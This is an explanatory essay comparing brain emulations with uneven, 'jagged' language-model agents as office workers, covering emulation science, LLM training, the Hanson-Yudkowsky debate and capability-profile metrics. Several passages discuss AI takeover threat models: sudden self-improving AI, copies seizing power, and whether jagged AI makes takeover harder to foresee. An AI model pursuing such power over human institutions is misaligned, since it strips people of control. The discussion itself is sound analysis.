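# Uneven Language Models and Humanlike Brain Emulations Compared as Workers

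## Two kinds of artificial worker

A brain emulation, or "em", is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one. Language models, which companies already pay for, are neural networks trained first to predict human text and then to follow instructions and complete tasks. Both could do the mental work that people are now paid to do, but their abilities would be very different.

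Handling disputed claims at an insurance company is an ordinary office job. An em of a woman with fifteen years in that department would know which loss adjusters write careful reports, remember how the company settled the last warehouse fire, and notice when a broker on the phone was hedging. With a login and a phone line, it could start work much as she would after a holiday, with her experience and her blind spots.

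An agent is a language model set up to act over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. An agent of late 2026 could read the whole claim file in about a minute, draft the reply in Portuguese, and write a program to search ten thousand old claims for a pattern. According to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an August 2026 programme from the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, models now complete software engineering tasks that take a professional a full day, though the host also saw key gaps. The agent would have no record of the warehouse fire unless someone had written it down and supplied the file. Its mistakes would also differ from the ones a claims manager has learned to look for. Researchers call a profile like this *jagged* because its strengths and weaknesses fall in very different places from a human's.

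### How to copy a brain

The idea of emulation comes from ordinary computing. A programmer who wants to run an old program on a new machine can study what the program does and write a new one that does the same. Or she can write an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one, so that the old program runs unchanged. She doesn't need to understand how the old program works to do this. Similarly, someone emulating a brain needs good models of brain cells, but not a theory of how billions of them together produce judgement or tact. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who wrote a book on the economics of brain emulations, drew this analogy in Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*.

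Hanson listed three technologies that brain emulation requires: brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, models of how every kind of brain cell processes signals, and cheap computers. He thought that none was good enough yet, but that all three probably would be within roughly a century.

Scanning at the necessary resolution destroys the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Technicians preserve the dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices often just tens of nanometres thick and image the slices with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron through the stack, and people then correct the software's errors. The result is a *connectome*, a diagram of which neurons connect to which. It can be written as a matrix whose entry $A_{ij}$ counts the connections from neuron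 $j$ to neuron $i$. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that this matrix leaves out the exact strength of each connection, the delay before a signal crosses it and the electrical properties of each cell.

Cell models have to supply the rest. The simplest treat a neuron as a unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold, while more detailed ones track the ion channels in its membrane. Modellers tune the unknown numbers until the model's activity matches recordings from a living brain, but they don't have enough data. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method yet captures individual spikes from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. Computing looks like the smaller obstacle. Large clusters of graphics chips have already run simulations approaching the scale of a human brain, though with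 much simplified cells. The remaining hardware limits have more to do with memory and the links between chips than with processing power.

The same paper distinguishes simulation from emulation. A *simulation* matches a system's outputs by any means, while an *emulation* matches them by reproducing the internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent an answer, because a diary contains far too little information to reconstruct its writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. So a chatbot can sound just like the claims handler without being an em of her.

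Research on brain emulation has reached only insects, and has not fully emulated even those. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) presents a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, which Google made with the research institute HHMI Janelia and others. The map covers over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system of adult male fruit fly*. Enthusiasts soon had versions of it playing video games. Mineault examined these demonstrations and concluded, "We have not uploaded flies." He found that most of the demonstrations whose code was available did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. One barely used its visual input, and others added a flexible trained controller on top of the wiring, and the controller produced the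 behavior.

An experiment published the month before shows how easily such demonstrations mislead. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring diagram of a nematode worm to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated body walked very much like a fly. Worms have no legs, so nobody could learn anything about either animal from the lifelike gait.

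Researchers are still far from emulating a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing each neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost more than eight trillion dollars to reconstruct, and mammalian neurons are bigger and harder to trace. Zanichelli and colleagues also guess that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the problem.

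### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model begins with text, in enormous quantities: books, websites, computer code, scientific papers. Software chops the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives the tokens up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next one. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, so that the token which actually came next gets a higher probability. Written out, training minimises

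$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The sum is small when the network gives high probability to what people really wrote. Nothing in the formula mentions law or chemistry. But a network that has picked up some law will do better at guessing how a contract continues, and one that has picked up some chemistry will do better on a lab report, so the pressure to predict pulls in a great deal of knowledge from every field that people write about.

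At this stage the network continues documents. If someone asks it a question, it may well produce more questions, because the internet contains lists of questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions followed well and on human judgements of which of two answers is better.

Developers then train the model by *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and reward, on tasks whose results a machine can check. If the task is to repair a program that fails a test, the model produces several different attempts, and a checker runs the test on each one. Training makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable. Mathematics problems with known answers work the same way. Over many such problems, the model picks up working habits that it learns only weakly from prediction alone, such as trying a second approach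 when the first one stalls.

The model still only produces text. It becomes an agent when engineers wrap it in a program that treats some of that text as commands. For example, the model writes a request to open a file, and the program opens the file and adds its contents to the text the model is working from. The model then writes its next request, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. The weights ordinarily stay fixed throughout, so the agent can use on Tuesday what it found out about the insurance company on Monday only if that information is still in the text or in saved notes. An em's emulated synapses, by contrast, would change with experience as hers do.

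Building either kind of worker doesn't require a theory of how thought works. A brain emulation would get its competence from the one brain it copies. A language model gets its competence from the writing of millions of people and from extensive practice on exercises that a computer can grade.

### From the 2008 debate to the market

People were comparing ems with other artificial minds well before language models were useful. In late 2008 Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the future of machine intelligence in a series of blog posts, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" refers to an AI improving itself very fast.) By Hanson's summary, they agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that the feasible approaches included emulating real brains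 and writing an intelligent program by hand. Hanson thought emulation would probably succeed first, since trends suggested it was two to six decades off. Yudkowsky favoured direct coding.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about how suddenly an AI could become powerful. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning at under 1 percent, and he took Yudkowsky to put it at over 10 percent. Yudkowsky reasoned that a mind able to improve its own design would get better at making further improvements. Hanson argued from economic history, in which innovations such as farming and industry spread among many competitors because knowledge leaks.

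Hanson used brain emulations, or ems, as his worked example of a broad transition. He wrote that once a project with a 1 percent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups will try. Most will fail, but eventually one will produce an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative, with its nearest rival probably not much more than a year behind. The leader will spend that time cutting costs, and someone will start selling ems once they cost substantially less than the wages of some profession whose members are available to scan. The world economy will then settle into a faster rate of growth, with many owners of ems and no single ruler. Hanson called these workers "bots" in the post and offered "ems" in the comments, a name Yudkowsky adopted. Yudkowsky objected that ems are "just people in silicon instead of carbon" and that the scenario amounted to more of the same,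 only faster. Carl Shulman, another contributor, argued that a group with millions of loyal copies could seize power.

Hanson expanded the picture into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, he described a world in which all humans soon have to retire, wages barely cover the cost of running an em, and the era may last only a year or two before something else replaces it.

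Language models reached the market first. They are built neither by writing abilities by hand nor by scanning a brain, the routes that the two men discussed. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an undated survey of experts from the early 2020s, when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, Hanson still guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first. His median date for human-level AI of any kind was about 2150, and he was fairly sure it would not come within thirty years. He argued that impressive demonstrations had appeared every decade since 1950, while AI's share of world income had stayed very low and risen very slowly.

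That estimate predates agents that can finish a day's programming, and it now looks much too slow. He was also asked about a demanding standard, a machine that matches or exceeds most humans in *every* intellectual domain. An em would meet that standard more or less as soon as it existed, but a language model could do a large part of the world's paid work and still fall short in some unusual domain. The order in which the two reach "human level" may therefore be a poor guide to which of them changes the economy first.

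In the book, Hanson gave at least a 5 percent unconditional chance that his analysis of ems would usefully inform the future. In a later post, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he raised his estimate to 80 percent. He reasoned that ems could run on the same fast hardware as any other software and, because they would be cheaper than humans, might win back jobs that people had already lost to computers. He assumed that no single team would "invent" general AI all at once and that software would improve through the slow accumulation of many specific tools. Language models only partly fit these assumptions. Several companies sell them, which matches the competition with leaks between rivals that Hanson expected, but they come from one general recipe that covers law, chemistry and programming together.

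An em that can do one job in the insurer's claims department can probably learn the others, so the company could replace its staff one for one. An agent that excels at half of every job leaves people with the other half, which might become worth more or less than before. The two kinds of worker may also differ in how quickly they spread to other firms, a process economists call *diffusion*, since one can fill an existing job and the other needs the work reorganized around it. Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about the danger of a *takeover*, in which AI systems gain decisive power over human institutions against human wishes. They pictured a machine that becomes overwhelmingly capable all at once. A jagged one might be formidable at breaking into computers but still unable to run a long project without help, and it is not obvious whether that makes a takeover less likely or only harder to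 see coming.

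## What abilities an emulated person would bring to work

The case for expecting an em to be a complete worker is short. A claims handler does her job with her brain, so a working copy of that brain should be able to do the job too. The argument has three premises:

1. The emulation is faithful, so it behaves as she would over months as well as minutes.
2. The skills that the job needs are in the part of her that the scan copies.
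3. The em has a body or an interface through which it can use those skills.

If all three premises are true, the em has her *capability profile*, the list of her performance levels across many tasks or abilities. The em can do whatever she can do, including using skills that neither she nor her manager could name. But any of the premises could be false.

### Where the premises could fail

An emulation can copy a brain more or less faithfully, and *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) ranks the degrees of faithfulness. At a low level, the software produces generic brain activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. At a higher level, an emulation has the full range of human behaviour and learning but resembles no particular person. The next level retains most of a particular person's memories and skills, and the one after that can fill a social role, such as a normal human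 job. Employers would be paying for an emulation that can do a job, but Sandberg and Bostrom mostly considered the lower levels because they found the criteria for this one poorly understood and hard to test.

Experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford disagreed about how much biological detail an emulation would need. Most answers ranged from a network of spiking neurons to a model that also tracks the chemicals inside each cell. Two participants thought that less might do, and two thought that early emulations might need the states of individual protein complexes. Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the question as unresolved in 2025. Randal Koene, who took part in the workshop, complained to MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the resulting paper was almost entirely about acquiring the brain's structure and did not explain how to find out what an unknown component does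 with its inputs, a problem he considered fundamental.

An em can be faithful without doing exactly what the original person would have done. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so the two would start to drift apart immediately. Sandberg and Bostrom require only that the em stay within the range of what the person might have done under the same noise. That is enough for most work. An emulated claims handler may word a letter differently than the original would have, but if the original usually wrote good letters, the em should too.

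The second premise is nearly true of office work. Some of her competence depends on things outside her head, namely old files, her authority to sign off a payment, and the colleague who knows how to fix the database. A login would give the em access to the files, and a manager could restore the authority. The em would remember the brokers she had dealt with, but they might not want to deal with an em. Sandberg and Bostrom also assume that accurate behaviour requires simulating only the brain and some parts of the body. Nobody has tested this assumption in a human.

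Sandberg and Bostrom thought bodies were a smaller problem. By 2008, an ordinary workstation could run a model of the human body with 200 rigid bones and more than 300 possible movements. An em with simulated hands at a simulated desk could do office work, and Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects most ems to work in virtual offices. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that a crude virtual environment might feel confining to a human mind. A convincing one for all the senses would need several hundred trillion calculations a second, but they considered this a tiny fraction of what the brain would need, so an employer would have little reason to economise on it.

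Physical jobs are harder for ems. Sandberg and Bostrom say that newly started ems may need time and effort to learn to use unfamiliar bodies. A surgeon's skill, for example, consists partly of motor commands tuned to her own fingers. Her em would remember the anatomy but be clumsy with robot hands, though it would also have her ability to practise.

### What comes with the brain besides knowledge

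Learning is the ability an early emulation is most likely to lack. In a living brain, connections strengthen, weaken, grow and disappear with use. A scan records them at a single moment, so modellers have to supply the rules for how they change. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems demonstrated a model of 139,255 fly neurons driving a simulated body. The body walks, turns and grooms its antennae, but Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the model cannot form a memory because it has no rules for changing its connections.

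Suppose that the first em of the claims handler had the same defect. It would still have her fifteen years of experience, since the scan captured the connections that store it. It could settle a familiar kind of claim and follow a conversation for as long as its ongoing brain activity retained what had been said. By the afternoon it would have forgotten the morning's phone call, and it would never learn the new claims software. It would have an expert's judgement but an amnesiac's memory, so its abilities would be as uneven as any language model's. The human pattern of abilities therefore depends on the emulation being good.

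A job interview would not reveal whether an emulated person could keep learning over long periods. Zanichelli and colleagues rate emulations partly by their learning horizon, on a scale from seconds through days to years, and only a long trial can test the longest horizons. Other defects could be just as hard to spot. Most current brain models leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that adjusts whole regions of the brain at once and affects mood and alertness in people. An emulation with faulty neuromodulation might know everything the original person knew but be unable to care about finishing a task.

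If the emulation does learn, it can build on what the handler already remembers, including which of her early decisions turned out badly. Such experience is hard to write down for someone else, because much of it is noticing that today's file resembles one from nine years ago.

She also has some sense of when she is wrong. People often feel uneasy about an answer before they can find the mistake in it. The same brain produces both the answer and the unease, so her em should hesitate over the same files she would. It would also be overconfident where she is. Her colleagues have had years to learn which of her opinions to check, and that knowledge would apply to the em.

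A faithful emulation would also have her social skill. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a demanding test, in which people who know the original try to tell whether they are dealing with her or the em. An em that passed could presumably calm an angry claimant as well as she does. No experiment supports any of this yet, and it all rests on the assumption that the emulation is faithful.

### One person is uneven too

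An em's abilities would be uneven. A lawyer's em cannot do surgery. If the lawyer is bad at arithmetic or never recognises a face, her em will have the same weakness, and more computing power alone will not fix it. A single em would know far less than a language model about most subjects.

An emulated person would have a human pattern of strengths and weaknesses, with a dependable *capability floor*, the level a worker reaches even in its weakest abilities. A lawyer in an operating theatre, for example, knows that she is not a surgeon. She can fetch one, follow simple instructions, refuse to operate and remember the next week what happened. Employers rarely list such abilities in job advertisements because nearly every adult applicant has them. Employers also know from long experience what a good lawyer is likely to be bad at, so those weaknesses don't surprise them.

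Covering many fields would require either emulating many people, with a surgeon's em for surgery and a lawyer's for contracts, or having copies of one able person study different things. Cold Takes' *The Duplicator*, an essay about an imaginary machine that copies people, illustrates the second approach with the biochemist Jennifer Doudna. Copies of her could go into physics, chemistry and computer science as well as biology, and then work together. This works only if the copies can still learn, and each field would take years of study, although fast hardware could shorten the wait.

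### What copying adds

Hanson told MIT IDE that most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans, while in his book he expects about a thousand families of copies, which he calls clans, to earn most wages. He compares the typical em to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. The first people scanned would be at the peak of their careers, because scanning would kill them and buyers would want their skills immediately. Later scans would be of younger people, who learn better. Choosing so few people would raise average ability a great deal, but all copies of a person would share that person's blind spots. If a claims handler is too trusting about water damage, an insurer that employs ten thousand copies of her will have the same problem with every copy.

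Copying also makes training cheap. One em can spend five years learning a trade, and the employer can then copy it, so the training cost per worker is the cost of training one em divided by the number of copies. Hanson adds that employers would want trainees to vary a lot and workers to vary little. If a hundred copies train in different ways and their final skill follows a bell curve, the best of them will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. An employer can keep and copy that one, so a wider spread among trainees means a better workforce.

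Many of the copies would not last long. A *spur*, as Hanson calls it, is a copy that an em makes for a short task, often about an hour of work, and that then ends or retires. He estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, which is close to what simple arithmetic gives. An em that works twelve hours a day needs two hours of computing for each hour of work, because it must also be run while it rests. An em that works eight hours a day needs three. A spur made from a rested em can work for nearly all of its short life, but what it learns is lost when it ends or retires, unless it leaves notes. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work, and employers who rely on them would give up much of the on-the-job learning that makes a faithful em attractive.

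Ems can also run at different speeds. Hanson assumes that hardware cost is roughly proportional to speed, from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. If an hour at human speed costs $c$, an hour at $s$ times that speed costs about $sc$ and yields $s$ hours of thought. Each hour of thought therefore still costs about $c$, but the employer gets the work sooner. Hanson expects managers and programmers to run fastest, and the typical em to run at about a thousand times human speed.

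At that speed, a claimant who pauses for one second before answering keeps the em waiting for nearly 17 minutes. A half-hour phone call would take it three weeks, and a document that arrives tomorrow would be more than two and a half years away. The em keeps its social skills but can't use them with anyone who runs at a different speed. Even other fast ems have to be close by. A human reaction takes roughly a tenth of a second, which becomes a ten-thousandth at this speed, and light travels only 30 kilometres in that time. A signal can therefore make a round trip without a noticeable delay only if the other em is within about 15 kilometres, which is Hanson's figure for comfortable meetings in virtual reality. A human-sized robot body would also seem far too slow to such an em, and Hanson calculates that a body it could control naturally would be millimetres tall.

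Employers could avoid most of this by moving the em to slower hardware whenever it has to deal with people or objects, but they would lose the speed for those parts of the job.

Fast ems would also age quickly in calendar time. Hanson argues that brains, like other complex systems that adapt to particular conditions, become inflexible with experience, and in the MIT interview he put an em's useful career at perhaps a century of its own time. At a thousand times human speed, a century takes about five weeks. The em would decline because old habits get in the way of new ones, not because cells die, which the software need not imitate. Nobody knows how a human mind behaves after two hundred years of experience, so the length of the career is a guess. An employer could restart from an archived younger copy, which would be more flexible but would lack everything the older one had learned since.

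### Ems that employers alter or choose for obedience

This assumes that employers want the human pattern. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander doubted that in his review of Hanson's book (*Book Review*, Slate Star Codex, 2016). He predicted that owners would strip ems of sexual desire almost at once, keep them on stimulants and go on removing things until the ems could think only about their current task.

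Hanson expects milder changes, partly because nobody would know how to make large ones. In a mailing-list exchange, *Critical take on The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), he compared the brain to decades-old financial software that survives only in its machine-readable version, which is easy to run but hard to redesign. He allows for perhaps a thousand useful tweaks, and thinks ems are more likely to lose some of their inclination towards art, sex or parenting than to lose a major human capacity altogether.

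Hanson also thinks that human habits of mind are useful at work. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that workers who take breaks are more productive, that people whose minds wander find problems they weren't asked to look for, and that people who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to those who build relationships with colleagues. A commenter under the post argued that changes to ems might still accumulate. An em that does the same work with 10 percent less processing could take over an entire industry, so even small improvements would pay for a lot of research. That seems right, and it makes Hanson's argument stronger for the first ems than for later ones.

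Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, argued on Econlib in June 2016 that employers could get robot-like workers without altering their minds. They would choose to emulate humble workaholics who have little personal life and serve without complaint, so ems would differ only modestly from other AI. In *Robin's Turing Test*, on the blog Bet On It, he wrote that docile workers would be more profitable because their owners need not spend anything on forcing them to obey. In a July 2016 Econlib post, he imagined owners running a few dozen copies of an em under life-or-death incentives to find out what it could achieve, then demanding as much from every other copy.

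In *Caplan Audits Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson answered that the most productive people he knew were not remotely robot-like, and asked for research showing otherwise. In *Caplan on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias), he granted that ems might be somewhat more submissive than workers today. But men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week in the early nineteenth century, and historians still understand them by analogy with people now. He also argued that threats of pain work mainly for routine physical labour. In *The Age of Em* (Bet On It), Caplan replied that this research covers workers who are free to quit, and cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who did difficult work quickly because they feared for their lives.

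Neither of them had good evidence about workers whom an employer can copy, test and own. But they disagree mostly about temperament, while Caplan's conclusion is about how much ems would differ from other AI. A docile claims handler still learns the new software, remembers the warehouse fire and knows when a claim is beyond her ability, but she can't read ten thousand files in an afternoon. An insurer that chose her for obedience would get an obedient human, whose abilities would be quite unlike a language model's.

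Caplan's objection is stronger where obedience itself reduces ability. He expected ems that never disagree with one another, and a claims handler who never disagrees won't warn her manager that the company has set aside too little money for a flood. The cheap testing he described would help employers here, because they could run obedient and argumentative copies on the same claims and see which lost less money.

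## What it means for a capability profile to be jagged

The term *jagged* comes from a field experiment that Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues ran in 2023 and described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*.

"Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier" reports an experiment on 758 consultants from the Boston Consulting Group, who were randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short lesson in prompting it. Some consultants worked through 18 tasks for an imaginary shoe company, such as inventing a product for a neglected market and writing the press release. Those with GPT-4 finished 12.2 percent more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1 percent faster, and produced work that graders rated more than 40 percent better. The other consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands to invest in. The spreadsheet they received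 looked sufficient, but they also had to read interview notes closely to reach the right answer. On this task, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

Both assignments were ordinary consulting work, and a consultant could not easily have guessed which one GPT-4 would do badly. Dell'Acqua and colleagues therefore described the limit of AI's abilities as a jagged frontier, with some tasks falling inside it and others that look no harder falling outside.

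These results are dated, since GPT-4 is long out of date. The researchers also picked the brand question because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities, so they could not estimate how common such tasks were. They graded consultants who had GPT-4's help, not GPT-4 alone, so some of the loss came from people trusting a plausible wrong answer. But how hard a task looks to a person is still a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. In an October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner gave the example of models from 2024 that answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

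### Unevenness, unreliability and specialisation

Researchers have since used the word "jagged" loosely. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) lists five senses from earlier work, including larger models doing worse on some tests and accuracy falling when a model reasons for longer. Anyone choosing between an em and an agent mainly needs to distinguish unevenness from unreliability and from ordinary specialisation.

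Unevenness is a difference in performance between tasks, and it can be predictable. A pocket calculator does arithmetic very well and nothing else, and its owner knows exactly when to use it.

A model is unreliable when its results differ within one kind of task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the typical case, in which a model answers one prompt correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. A change in phrasing or formatting can be enough to cause the error. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) warn that a model's results can vary wildly even when it repeats an identical task, especially a complex one with many steps.

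Suppose one agent settles every storm claim correctly and gets every fire claim wrong, while another gets half of each right in no discernible pattern. If the two kinds of claim are equally common, both agents are right half the time. The insurer can give the storm claims to the first agent and keep the fire claims for its staff, but somebody has to check every claim the second agent handles. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, make the same point with a high jumper. A coach can predict an athlete's next jump from knowing that she clears two metres, but not from knowing only that she cleared 85 percent of her attempts, because that figure leaves out how high the bars were. They conclude that a weaker system with systematic failures can be easier to deploy than a stronger one with unpredictable failures.

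Better models are not necessarily more consistent across questions. Mathur and colleagues asked 30 versions of language models 155 open-ended scientific questions and counted how many distinct, coherent ideas each produced before running out. Weak models had few ideas on every question, while the strongest, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had few on some and a great many on others. This is weaker evidence of unreliability than it looks, because a count with no upper limit tends to vary more as its average rises, and all of these models are now old.

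Human workers specialise by learning different things on top of the basic abilities that nearly all adults share. Prunty and colleagues point out that employers can't take those abilities for granted in a language model, which may know more law than a lawyer yet lack a basic ability that no interviewer would think to ask about.

### The jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a way to put a number on unevenness. The authors, all at Google DeepMind, start from a test that both people and the model have taken. If people average $\mu_i$ on test $i$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$, and the model scores $x_i$, then its normalised score is

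$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right).$$

The fraction measures how far the model is from the average person, in units of the usual spread among people. A value of 1 puts it ahead of about 84 percent of them if human scores follow a bell curve. The rest of the formula clips any value beyond a limit $C$, for example 3, so that one extreme result can't swamp the others. The *jaggedness index* is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all $N$ tests:

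$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i - \bar{z}'\right)^2},$$

where $\bar{z}'$ is their mean. $J$ is zero for a system that is equally far above or below people on every test, so a uniformly hopeless system counts as perfectly smooth. It reaches its maximum, $C$, when half the scores are at the upper limit and half at the lower.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two tests. One is AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics competition for strong American school students. The human average was 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which gives a normalised score of $(13.20 - 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99$. The other is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples. People averaged 64.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 22.8, and the model got 41 percent, for a normalised score of −1.02. With only two tests,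 $J$ is half the gap between the normalised scores, or about 1.50. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, had normalised scores of 2.29 and 0.47, so its $J$ was 0.91.

Two tests illustrate the method but can't establish a trend. $J$ fell only because the puzzle score rose from 41 to 75 percent; the improvement in mathematics alone would have raised it. The tests also have ceilings. Full marks would give 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so any model that got everything right would have a $J$ of 0.47, however uneven it was on harder material.

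$J$ also depends on whom the model is compared with. The human scores in mathematics come from people whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, but the human scores on the puzzles do not. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had been compared with ordinary adults in mathematics, it would probably have reached the limit of 3, and its $J$ would have been about 2.0.

The choice of tests also affects $J$. A model that scores two standard deviations above average on five tests and two below on another five has a $J$ of 2. If someone replaces four of the low-scoring tests with four on which the model scores two standard deviations above average, $J$ drops to 1.2, although the model is the same. Morris and colleagues suggest choosing tests from a list of mental abilities, practical skills or tasks for which people actually use AI. They hope the index will give early warning about effects on employment and about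 loss of control over AI, but someone would first have to choose a good list.

### How an em would score

An em's $J$ would not be zero. The population average is zero on every test by definition, but any one person is better at some things than at others. *Intraindividual Variability across Neuropsychological Tests* reports that, in a sample of older adults, the spread of a person's scores across 15 tests averaged 8.69 points, on a scale where 10 points are one standard deviation. That corresponds to a $J$ of roughly 0.87.

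People differ a great deal in how uneven their abilities are. Buczylowska and Petermann (2018), in *Intraindividual Variability in Executive Function Performance in Healthy Adults*, gave 444 adults six tests of planning, judgement and similar abilities. The gap between a person's best and worst results was eleven times as large for the most uneven participant as for the least uneven, and it tended to shrink with age.

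People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which limits how uneven a person's abilities can be. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single common factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in human scores. If every pair of tests correlated equally, that factor would be a person's average score, and the remaining 40 to 60 percent would be variation around that average. The typical $J$ would then be between $\sqrt{0.4}$ and $\sqrt{0.6}$, or about 0.63 to 0.77, a little below the measured figure.

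By this measure Gemini 3 Pro, at 0.91, is about as jagged as an ordinary older adult. The comparison is very rough because one value comes from two tests and the other from fifteen different ones. Even with identical tests, an em and a language model could have the same $J$ and very different profiles, because clipping removes much of what distinguishes them.

Suppose an em is average on nine tests and three standard deviations above average on a tenth, which gives it a $J$ of 0.9. Now suppose an agent is also average on nine tests, and the tenth measures reading speed. If people read 250 words a minute on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and the agent reads 100,000, it is almost 2,000 standard deviations above average. Clipping reduces that score to 3, so the agent's $J$ is also 0.9. Without clipping, its $J$ would be about 600, and the other nine scores would hardly affect it.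 Some limit is therefore necessary, but with one in place, $J$ can be the same whether the highest score is a gifted person's best subject or a *spike* that no human could approach.

Clipping hides weaknesses in the same way. If 99 percent of adults can remember what a colleague told them yesterday, the standard deviation on a pass-or-fail test of that ability is only about 0.10, and a system that fails is about ten standard deviations below average. Clipping changes its score to −3, the same as for a very poor result on a difficult exam. These near-universal abilities make up the human capability floor, so $J$ is least informative about the abilities that employers take for granted. An em and an agent differ in the size of their extremes and in which abilities are weak, and both differences are easier to see in the unclipped scores than in a single number.

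Strong correlations between benchmark scores also don't show that models have even abilities, because the models could all share one strange profile and improve together. Krakauer looked at 19 language models with results on the same five benchmarks and found that one common factor explained 90 percent of the variation, far more than in people. This doesn't establish that models are less jagged than humans, since the analysis compares models only with one another and later models tend to be better at everything. Prunty and colleagues found a similar profile in all six of the Google and OpenAI models they tested. The models were strongest in knowledge, language and social understanding and weakest in planning and in reasoning about objects, and the differences between abilities were much larger than those between models. The size of those differences is uncertain because a given level on the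 scale may not be equally demanding for every ability.

### A profile based on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores two OpenAI models on ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, using tests adapted from ones designed for people. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over a century by finding which mental tests people tend to do similarly well on.

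| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score more than doubled, but the profile became slightly more uneven. The standard deviation across the ten abilities rose from 2.7 points to 3.1, because GPT-5 reached full marks in some abilities and still scored zero for storing new memories. These figures are not comparable with $J$, which is measured in human standard deviations, and they come from models that newer ones have since overtaken.

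Each ability can earn at most ten points. A model that knows more than any human gets no extra credit for it, so the profile shows gaps clearly but doesn't show superhuman strengths. The profile also excludes physical skills. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score does not directly predict automation.

They also warn against relying on the total score. A system could score 90 and still be unable to store new memories, which they compare to amnesia. An early em that could not form memories might have that profile. Even a perfect em would rarely score 100, since that requires mastery of all ten abilities, which few people have.

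Developers building agents often make up for a model's missing memory by giving it a great deal of text at once, and for its unreliable recall by giving it a search tool, which can hide both weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they fail on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, since that is what people will use. They would score the system on each of ten abilities by the percentage of a representative sample of adults it outperforms.

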